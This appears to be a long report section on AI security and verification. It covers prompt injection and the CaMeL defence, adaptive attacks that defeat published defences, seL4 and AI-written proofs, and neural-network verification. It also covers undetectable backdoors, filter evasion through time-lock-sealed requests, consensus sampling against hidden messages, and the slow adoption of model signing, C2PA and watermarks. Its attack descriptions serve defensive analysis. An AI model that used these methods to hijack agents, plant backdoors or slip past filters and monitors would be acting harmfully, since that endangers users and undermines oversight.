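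In April, Anthropic had already begun a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. If each engineer spent two to three months on this, the effort took 25 to 38 person-years. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But it says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

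The earliest incident also took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Copying a one-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second would take about as long. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic watches its own clusters more closely than it watched those tests, but a bandwidth cap only gives someone more time to notice the theft.

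Anthropic was also creating training environments faster than it could vet them, so it stopped all changes to them for about a month in the spring. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for misconfiguration and other faults. People had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. A year earlier, 5.2 percent of the company's staff worked on security, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent its own standard called for. This experience suggests that the hard part is applying familiar rules to every new system, including partners' systems, though one company's experience can't show how many people would be enough.

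### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent that reads e-mails, web pages and files will sometimes come across text written to mislead it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the text it is working on as one stream of tokens, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a web page as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that can read private files and send messages could leak the files this way, even if its developer and user both have good intentions.

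Allen and colleagues' doubts about training models and filtering their inputs apply here too. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection an unsolved problem and judge the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) support this. Researchers from several AI companies and universities adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for many of these defences were near zero.

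*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, 2025) presents CaMeL, which instead limits what a model can do after a prompt injection succeeds. CaMeL separates the user's instructions from untrusted data and tracks what each piece of data may be used for. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

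1. A planning model reads the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Text in the notes can't add a step, because the program already exists.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no access to tools, so the worst it can do is return a wrong value.
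4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. One policy might allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have permission to read it.

If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own, the second model may well return the attacker's address. The interpreter then finds that the attacker isn't allowed to receive the document, and it blocks the message or asks the user. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the change.

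### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts. The agent completed 77 percent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. CaMeL typically used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. The extra tokens are a noticeable expense for a busy service, but this overhead is far smaller than that of encrypted computation.

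Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover because the planner must write its program before the system has read the data. It can't plan for a request like "do everything on the to-do list in this file", since the steps are in the file. Letting the file determine the steps would bring back the weakness that CaMeL removes.

Writing and maintaining policies is the larger burden in practice. Someone has to write rules for every tool, decide who may see each kind of data, and update the rules when the tools or staff change. The AgentDojo benchmark has a small, fixed set of tools, while a large company may have thousands, with permissions that are often out of date. Loose rules let more attacks through, but strict rules require users to approve more actions, and people who have to approve many harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests.

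Even with good policies, CaMeL doesn't stop malicious text from making the second model write a misleading summary, because that breaks no rule about where data may go. CaMeL also relies on the planning model being trustworthy. If that model had harmful aims, it could write a harmful program, and only the policies could block it. CaMeL is therefore much better evidence about protecting honest agents from hostile text than about confining dishonest ones.

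*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. This is harder because such an agent normally looks at the screen before deciding on each click. In the paper's design, the planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected models, a far greater loss than on AgentDojo. The design also has a new weakness, because an attacker who can change what appears on the screen may steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Blocking this took measures beyond separating instructions from data.

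## Formal verification and the difficulty of specifying safety

CaMeL's interpreter and the programs that guard model weights can fail if an attacker exploits a bug in them. Formal verification covers every possible input, whereas testing finds only some bugs. Verifying ordinary software is expensive but works, and AI is making it cheaper. For neural networks, verification has so far worked only for narrow properties of networks much smaller than today's language models. Even much better tools couldn't prove that a model is safe, because nobody has precisely defined what that means.

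### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, which does little more than keep programs apart and control how they communicate. Device drivers, file systems and everything else run as ordinary programs on top of it. Each program holds tokens called capabilities, each of which gives it access to one piece of memory or one communication channel, so the kernel can enforce least privilege in fine detail.

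Researchers in Sydney completed the first correctness proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, it covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line of code verified. People wrote it by hand, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified every step. Verifying the C code uncovered 144 bugs, while testing and student projects had found 16 before verification began.

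Published figures for the effort behind seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they cover different work. Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, one of seL4's developers, counts 11 for the correctness proof, excluding the reusable tools (Heiser (2026), in *seL4*). Trustworthy Systems' figure of 25 also includes designing and writing the kernel, new research, and those tools. The group thought it could repeat the project in under 10 person-years.

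Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so larger programs are much harder to verify. A conventional kernel such as Linux is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as long, the 11 person-years needed to verify the microkernel would become 11 million. Splitting the kernel into a thousand independent parts would cut this to 11,000, but real parts depend on one another. It therefore makes more sense to verify a small kernel and a few small programs that enforce the important rules. Heiser reports that automated tools look able to verify components of a few hundred lines, because seL4 keeps them separate.

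The proof also rests on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. The proof doesn't cover the assembly code or about 1,200 lines of start-up code, though people have reviewed both. It assumes that the hardware works as documented and that nobody has tampered with it. On some processors, it no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because a separate tool checks that the compiled program matches the C code.

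Some of the assumptions fit AI servers badly. The proof requires that any device with direct access to main memory, such as a GPU, be absent or behave properly. A server would therefore need a verified GPU driver, or hardware that reliably limits which memory the GPU can reach. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing, and the verified kernel runs on only one processor core, while AI servers have dozens. Researchers are working on both limits.

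For now, seL4 seems better suited to a small guard machine, such as the gateway that caps how much data leaves a weight enclave, than to the server that runs the model. It may also help with audits in secure hardware. An abstract for the seL4 Summit 2026 describes work at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC to run seL4 inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. This would greatly reduce how much software the developer and auditor have to inspect, though support for attestation was still in development.

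### What AI-written proofs save

He, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. They trained small language models on existing seL4 proofs and tested them on about 2,800 other seL4 theorems. The model generates possible next steps in a proof, and Isabelle tries them. Other tools discard any step that leads to a false statement, and the search continues from the most promising partial proof. If the search fails, an older automated prover tries to complete the proof.

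The system proved 77.6 percent of the theorems, compared with 40.3 percent for the older prover alone. But the theorems it proved were mostly the easier ones, and their human-written proofs contained only 36.2 percent of all the lines of proof in the test. It proved about 20 percent of the 393 theorems whose human-written proofs were longer than ten lines.

The paper also reports that the system would save experts 79.8 percent of their proof-writing effort. This figure comes from a simulation in which the system received the first part of a human proof and tried to complete the rest. Nearly all of the saving comes from the 77.6 percent of theorems that the system proved without help, and a theorem with a one-line proof counts as much as one with a hundred-line proof. The share of proof lines is probably a better measure of the effort saved. If effort is proportional to lines, the system would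 have saved about 4 of the 11 person-years that Heiser counts.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a whole proof at once and explain each step. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from parts of the seL4 project that its developers consider important. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, which GPT-4 achieved on a different set of 340 theorems. The new model also proved 53.88 percent of the theorems in three cryptography projects.

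Both groups used small models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. He and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on an seL4 theorem with a three-step proof, and both failed, partly because they cited lemmas that don't exist. Those models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because Isabelle rejects any invalid step. However, Isabelle will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In both studies, people had already written the code, the theorem statements about it and the definitions those statements use. An AI that wrote these too could make a mistake that no proof checker would detect.

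In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct, a company that develops zero-knowledge provers, reports that a mistake in the trusted base (the definitions and statements on which the proofs depend) had weakened one of its theorems. Succinct saw no sign that the AI had tried to cheat. It found most of its problems only after building a tool that helped people review the work. It now recommends writing the trusted base by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

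Writing proofs is also only part of formal verification. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, observes that much of the work consists of choosing abstractions, analysing requirements and reorganising code after an earlier decision turns out badly. AI agents can help with these tasks, but someone has to decide whether the result describes the system people wanted. For seL4, that means reading a specification whose simplest version is about 3,000 lines long. This is far shorter than the 200,000 lines of proof, but checking it is slow work for experts, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't speed it up.

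### Proving a property of a neural network

Neural networks are poorly suited to human-written proofs because their behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Verification tools instead calculate limits on a network's output using bound propagation, which starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the range in which every value must lie.

A tiny network is enough to show the method. It uses ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network takes one number x, computes two intermediate values, and subtracts one from the other:

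h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is between −1 and 1.

1. The simplest method calculates a separate range for each value. h₁ is between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 is between −3 and 1, h₂ is also between 0 and 1. So y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the specification. The limit is loose because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, while h₂ is 0 only when x is 0.5 or less, so the two can't happen together.
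2. A better method keeps track of how both values depend on x by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Over this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never below (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting these gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4. The x terms cancel, which leaves y ≤ 0.75. This is closer, but still not enough.
3. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0, both intermediate values are 0, so y is 0. If x is at least 0, then h₁ equals x, and h₂ is never below (2x − 1)/2. So y is at most x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. The output is below 0.6 in both cases, which proves the specification.

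In a deeper network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. If every layer doubled the excess, 32 layers would multiply it by about 4 billion. Splitting the analysis into cases tightens the ranges, but every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split. Thirty such ReLUs can produce up to about a billion combinations, and 50 can produce up to about a quadrillion. Good tools can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the number left to check still grows exponentially with the number of these ReLUs. Language models also contain softmax and multiply intermediate values by one another, and both operations need their own bounds.

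Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on GPUs. Eight teams competed the previous year on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). To deter false claims, the organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

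The networks vary greatly in size. ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses networks with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is roughly 3,000 times larger than VGG-16. The tools are less capable than the networks' sizes suggest, because a problem is much easier when the specification allows only tiny changes to the input. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. The tools also didn't necessarily solve every problem about each network in the competition.

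Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use floating point, which rounds numbers. A proof about the exact network might therefore not hold for the network that runs, unless the tool also accounts for rounding. The organisers now check every claimed violation with one fixed version of the software, but admit that results very close to the limit can still depend on numerical details.

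### A proof covers only the written statement

Even if these tools could handle the largest language models, someone would still have to write down what to prove. This was manageable for seL4 because security researchers have long had formal definitions of isolation, for instance that one program can't change another's data without permission. Even for seL4, though, Heiser writes that what people expect of a specification is "inherently informal and thus not formally verifiable". The seL4 team narrowed the gap between the specification and these expectations by proving that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, but people still had to judge whether the definitions of these properties were right.

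No comparable definition exists for a safe language model. For example, a developer might require that a model not help anyone make a biological weapon. A ban on certain words is easy to state formally, but the model could give the same help in other words. The developer could instead require that a trained classifier accept every output, which can also be stated formally. But the classifier is itself a neural network that makes mistakes, so proving that it accepts every output would not prove that the outputs are safe.

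Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on facts outside the text. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a nurse or an attacker, and an attacker could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and send them to different services. A specification that applies to one answer at a time can't account for these facts, and specifying an answer's consequences requires describing the world as well as the model.

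The same limit applies to cryptographic proofs. Suppose a developer uses a zero-knowledge proof, as in the test procedure of Liang and colleagues, to show that its committed model refused 990 of an auditor's 1,000 harmful requests. The proof shows that the scoring program classified 990 of the model's outputs on these requests as refusals. It doesn't show that the program classifies refusals correctly, or that the model would refuse the same requests in another language or after a long conversation.

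Statistically, the result generalizes only to requests like those in the test. If the auditor drew the 1,000 requests at random from some larger collection, the refusal rate for the whole collection is probably between 98 and 99.5 percent. But attackers search for requests that work instead of choosing at random, and they keep trying. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

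### Undetectable backdoors

A trainer could also deliberately build a model that passes every test but misbehaves on inputs the trainer chooses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how to do this with a classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. If it does, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, the classifier behaves normally. Testers can't forge such a signature, so they could send inputs for years without triggering the backdoor. The argument assumes only that secure digital signatures exist and that the testers have limited computing power.

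This construction doesn't rule out detection by someone who can read the weights, since the component that checks signatures might be visible there. A second construction resists such inspection too, under a stronger assumption about how hard certain mathematical problems are. It applies to simple models that rely on randomly chosen features. The trainer tampers with the random choices, and the resulting weights look like those of an honestly trained model, even to someone who has the training data.

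The two results rule out the claim that enough outside testing can show that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor. They don't show that backdoors arise by accident, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The second construction doesn't cover language models, and it fails if the trainer can't choose the random numbers. A training protocol could prevent the trainer from choosing them by having the auditor help pick them.

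### Filters outside the model

Many companies put filters around a model to block harmful requests and answers. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can't be made safe with such filters. Their main result concerns filters on prompts and uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message quickly but take a set amount of computation to open. A model that can do this computation can read a harmful request sealed in a puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't read the request or distinguish the puzzle from an ordinary prompt.

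The result depends on several conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must be secure, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter must have much less computing power than the model.
- The filter can send the model test prompts during its own training, but can't see the model's weights or internal values.
- The model must be one that follows such hidden requests. The researchers construct one, and concede that its behaviour may be contrived.

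Two further results cover filters that can run for much longer, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another result concerns filters on answers and holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the measure of harm, so the filter has no practical way to tell a harmful answer from a safe one. This big assumption may be reasonable for a complex business plan whose effects appear years later, but not for a well-known explosive's recipe.

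The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the claim that no method of building filters outside a model works for every possible model. This is narrower than the researchers' own conclusion that such filters can't make a model safe. A filter may still stop most of the attacks people attempt. The main result doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal values or are as powerful as the model, though the researchers ask who would then check that the filter itself is safe. The theorems also don't apply to limits on an agent's actions, such as CaMeL's, which don't depend on recognising a malicious prompt.

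The researchers respond to the charge that such attacks are contrived by arguing that others that first looked artificial later caused real losses. They cite a flaw in Ethereum, a blockchain, that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This precedent is a good reason not to rely on filters alone when a model's developer may be hostile, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which nobody designed to open sealed requests.

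### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that developers should aim for proofs in spite of these difficulties. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
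- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

The proof may give a probability instead of a certainty, for example that the chance of a serious accident stays below one in a million per year. Supporters argue that testing can't give this kind of assurance for rare disasters, or for an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test. They also expect AI to do much of the proving. A powerful but untrusted AI could write the proof, and a small, simple program could check it, as Isabelle does for seL4.

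The main objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. The seL4 proof needs a model of only the processor, a machine that people designed and documented, and it still assumes that the chip has no faults. A proof about an AI that gives medical or political advice would need a model of human bodies or societies. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the theories and measurements needed for strong proofs about such systems don't exist, and that better AI is unlikely to supply them soon.

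The strength of a safety proof depends heavily on its world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The proof then guarantees only that the overall risk is below about 1 percent. Improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly change this figure, so lowering it substantially would require a better world model.

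One reply is to limit the method to areas that engineers already model well. Dalrymple has pursued this in Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government research agency ARIA. One possible use is balancing an electricity grid. An AI could propose how to run the grid, and a verified program would accept only proposals that respect the physical limits of the lines and generators. This seems feasible because engineers have detailed models of power grids. The method doesn't make a general-purpose assistant safe, because such an assistant has no fixed set of actions to check.

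Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, also put the guarantee outside the AI. A separate controller checks every command against signed rules before it reaches a machine such as a car. They claim that the guarantee would hold against an AI of unlimited intelligence, provided that the AI can't attack the hardware. But they also assume that people can write rules which would prevent serious harm if fully enforced. They point out that people can update the rules as new risks appear. That is reasonable for gradual changes, but an update comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. Enforcing the rules in a car also depends on sensors. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the controller could approve a command that satisfies every rule and still causes a death.

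Engineers can also monitor a system for signs that their assumptions no longer hold. At the seL4 Summit 2026, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described tools that check whether a running system and its individual components meet their formal requirements. AI agents draft the models, code and proofs, and people review them at set points, including when the properties are written. Monitoring can limit the damage from a wrong assumption if there is time to switch to a safe state, for example by shutting down a power station. But a company can't take back dangerous instructions that its model has already given to a user.

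A different approach avoids defining safety at all. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models and release an output only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. Suppose there are three models, and the user expects at least two to be safe. The program picks a model at random, takes an output from it and asks all three how likely they were to produce that output. It then accepts the output with the probability

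average of the two lowest probabilities ÷ average of all three

If three models assign an output probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the program accepts it 83 percent of the time. If one model has hidden a message in the output, the probabilities might be 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0298, and the program accepts it only 1 percent of the time. After a set number of rejections, the program gives no answer. With a limit of ten attempts, the chance of an unsafe output is at most ten times the average for the two safest models. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", so the method can be used without specifying one.

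The method still produces an unsafe result if all the models are unsafe or if the same trick works on every one. Two safe language models may also word the same answer so differently that each assigns the other's version a very low probability, in which case the program would rarely answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this a crucial limitation and leave most of the work on it to future research. The method looks more promising against a backdoor, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in at least two of the three models.

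## Why available methods are adopted slowly

A developer can use a hash and a digital signature to prove that a downloaded model file is the one it published. This takes very little computing, but most people who publish models still don't do it. Signed model files, signed records attached to images, and text watermarks all add little computing overhead, so they give a fair idea of what else slows adoption. The evidence points mostly to weak incentives and to steps that only work if several companies cooperate.

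### Signed model files

A model usually consists of several files. To sign it, the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The user checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files, and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends this method because it lets users check only the files they need. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them, but not that the model behaves well.

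How much time hashing adds to model delivery depends heavily on when engineers do it. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, which is under 2.5 seconds for a 140-gigabyte model that takes 40.7 minutes to download. Hashing the files in a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53 percent.

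Few people sign unless they have to. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared four sites where developers publish software or models, using data from 2023:

| Site | Was signing required? | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Yes, since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged software) | No | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python software) | No; dropped signatures in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
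| Hugging Face (AI models) | No | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, developers signed only about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and 296 of those signatures were valid. These signatures covered individual changes, and the data predate the current standard for signing whole models. Voluntary signing can be more common. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion recorded changes to software.

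Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when developers upload them. Automatic signing looks promising because the developer has nothing extra to learn. But Nvidia and Google both helped create the signing standard, so their use of it is weak evidence of what other companies will do.

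A signature is also useful only if someone checks it. According to Kliukovkin, operators who download models to serve them still have to set up the check by hand. Many use Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster, which can check signatures before it starts a program. But the program downloads the model's weights after it starts, so this check doesn't cover them. Kliukovkin proposed adding a second check to the downloader of KServe, a common model-serving platform, but KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

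Even a diligent user may have no relevant signature to check. People who run models on their own computers usually download compressed versions, often made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The person who compressed them could sign the result, but that would show only who made it, not that it was compressed faithfully from the original.

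A user could instead repeat the compression and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the process, although the original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of them. This is partly because GGUF has no field for details such as compiler settings.

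Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight model files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. With only the published information, they reproduced one. Once they also knew a compiler setting and which number format each part of the model used, they reproduced seven on an ordinary Intel-type processor. The compiler setting raised one model's perplexity by 0.06 percent, which is within the measurement error. Publishers could therefore make many of these files checkable with almost no effort or loss of quality, but they have had little reason to.

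### Content records that get lost on the way

C2PA is a standard for attaching signed records to images, audio and video. The program that creates an image adds a record of how it made the image, called a Content Credential, and a hash of the content, and signs both. Anyone with the file can then check the signature and see whether the content has changed. The record is part of the file's metadata, so a program can remove it without changing the image.

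Records of a video's origin are often lost by accident. The Decoder found that videos from OpenAI's generator Sora kept their records if the user clicked the download button, but lost them if the user right-clicked and chose "Save as". The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a record to eight social media platforms, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube added a warning, which was in a description that viewers had to open.

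In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. In a smaller test in March 2026, Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14 percent (15 of 105). All the platforms except Instagram had improved since the first test.

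A C2PA record reaches viewers only if the generator attaches it and the platform both keeps and shows it. If each of these three steps independently happens 80 percent of the time, viewers see a label only 51 percent of the time. A company that attaches records therefore gets little benefit if others drop them. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind C2PA, but Indicator found no C2PA records on images and videos from Meta's website meta.ai. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, points out that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, while other platforms did not.

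Cost doesn't seem to explain much of this. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said platforms have the engineers to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will. Both men promote the standard, so they have a reason to play down the difficulties. But the platforms did not dispute the first audit's findings, and none publicly cited computing cost.

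### Text watermarks before and after the law

Plain text has no metadata to carry a signed record, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes a method in which the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before choosing each token, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Google's SynthID chooses tokens by a different procedure, but its detector also looks for a statistical pattern that only the holder of the key can find.

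If half the vocabulary is green for each token, text without a watermark should have about 100 green tokens in 200. The chance of it having 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000, so a count that high is fairly strong evidence of a watermark. Short texts are harder to identify. In a text of 40 tokens, at least the same proportion of green, 26 tokens, would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Computer code is also hard to identify because there is often only one sensible next token, which leaves little room for a pattern.

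OpenAI built a text watermark years ago but never released it, as MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) notes. The company said in 2024 that determined users could easily remove the watermark, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that nearly 30 percent of users in an OpenAI survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, but a company that expected to lose even a few percent of its users would have a strong reason to wait for its competitors to watermark first.

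Article 50 of the EU's AI Act partly removed that reason. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the company is adding a watermark to comply with the Act, and that the watermark has no practical effect on quality. It applies worldwide to models launched from 2 August onwards. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that Anthropic announced the watermark in a help-centre update, which suggests that the company saw it more as a legal duty than a selling point.

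The law sped up adoption but didn't make watermarks much stronger. InfoQ reports that a free tool for removing them gained thousands of followers on a code-sharing site in less than a day. Translating or paraphrasing the text can also weaken the watermark. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out, because they control how tokens are chosen.

Companies have also been slow to provide working detectors. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day and requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. Ten days later, Indicator could find no such tool for seven of the 13 companies it examined. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image made with the company's own generator.

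### When adoption pays

A company that considers only its own interests will adopt a method if

avoided loss + customer demand + expected penalties > computing + staff + delay

Avoided loss is the harm to the company that the method prevents, and customer demand is the extra profit from customers who value the assurance. The expected penalty is the fine for not adopting the method multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

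Suppose a company plans a $100 million training run and could add checks that would raise its computing cost by 5 percent, or $5 million. It would also spend $2 million on staff, and testing the new software would delay the run by ten days, at $400,000 a day. The checks would reduce the chance of a serious incident costing the company $300 million by one percentage point, for an expected saving of $3 million. Customers who want the assurance would bring in another $2 million in profit.

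| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Avoided loss to the company | $3 million |
| Customer demand | $2 million |
| Expected penalties | $0 |
| **Total benefit to the company** | **$5 million** |
| Computing | $5 million |
| Staff | $2 million |
| Delay | $4 million |
| **Total cost** | **$11 million** |

The company would lose $6 million by adopting the checks, so it doesn't adopt them. It still wouldn't if a breakthrough eliminated the computing cost, because staff and delay would cost $6 million and the benefit is $5 million. Model signing is in a similar position, since it takes almost no computing but still requires some effort and brings the developer little extra income.

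The same safeguard can still be worth its cost to society as a whole. Suppose the incident would also cause $2 billion of harm to people outside the company. Reducing its chance by one percentage point is worth $20 million to them, which brings the total benefit to $25 million, more than twice the cost. Economists call the harm to outsiders an externality. A company that doesn't have to pay for it will adopt too few safeguards, even if it calculates everything correctly.

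A penalty can make up the missing $6 million. If the company has a turnover of $10 billion and the law allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, and a 2 percent chance of paying it has an expected cost of $6 million. A legal duty would also reduce the cost of delay, since part of that cost comes from rivals who launch first, and they would have to run the same checks.

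Security methods are adopted sooner when whoever pays for the protection also benefits from it, as has happened with blockchains. Allen and colleagues describe blockchain developers as some of the earliest widespread users of advanced cryptography and a major force behind better zero-knowledge proofs. Programs in trusted hardware now help build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum. A blockchain company can lose its own or its users' money within minutes of a failure, while an AI developer usually loses nothing if it can't prove which model it served.

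Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about demand. He suggests that companies and countries would buy more from a provider that could prove how it handles their data, and that one verification system could cut costs by showing compliance with many rules at once. Both effects would encourage adoption, but he doesn't estimate how large they are. He also describes the main deterrent, which is that AI companies and states fear revealing anything that might help their competitors. Even a method designed to protect secrets requires a company to let outsiders inspect a process it would prefer to keep private.

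### Skills, tools and standards

Few people know both cryptography and machine learning well. Researchers have still managed to build provers, and Sable and FlashProve-Next each had a single author. The shortage probably matters more for companies that would have to run such a prover every day, repair it when it breaks and adapt it to new models. Even specialists can make serious mistakes, as in the zkLLM code that accepted altered weights, and a company without specialists would be unlikely to notice one.

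Ordinary developers struggle with much simpler cryptography. In 2023, problems with public keys caused more than 99 percent of the invalid signatures on Maven Central and PyPI. Some developers let their keys expire, and others never put them where users could find them. Of the Maven Central files whose keys eventually expired, developers had signed 16.8 percent after the expiry date. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its software handled most of the signing process and blocked uploads of invalid signatures. Good tools can therefore make up for some of the missing expertise.

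Installing new tools takes time. Kubernetes recently gained a way to deliver models in the same form as other software, which would let its existing security checks cover model weights. Kliukovkin expects many clusters to lack this feature for years, because operators are slow to upgrade systems that work. Secure hardware takes even longer, because only a few chip makers can improve it and their customers have little power to hurry them.

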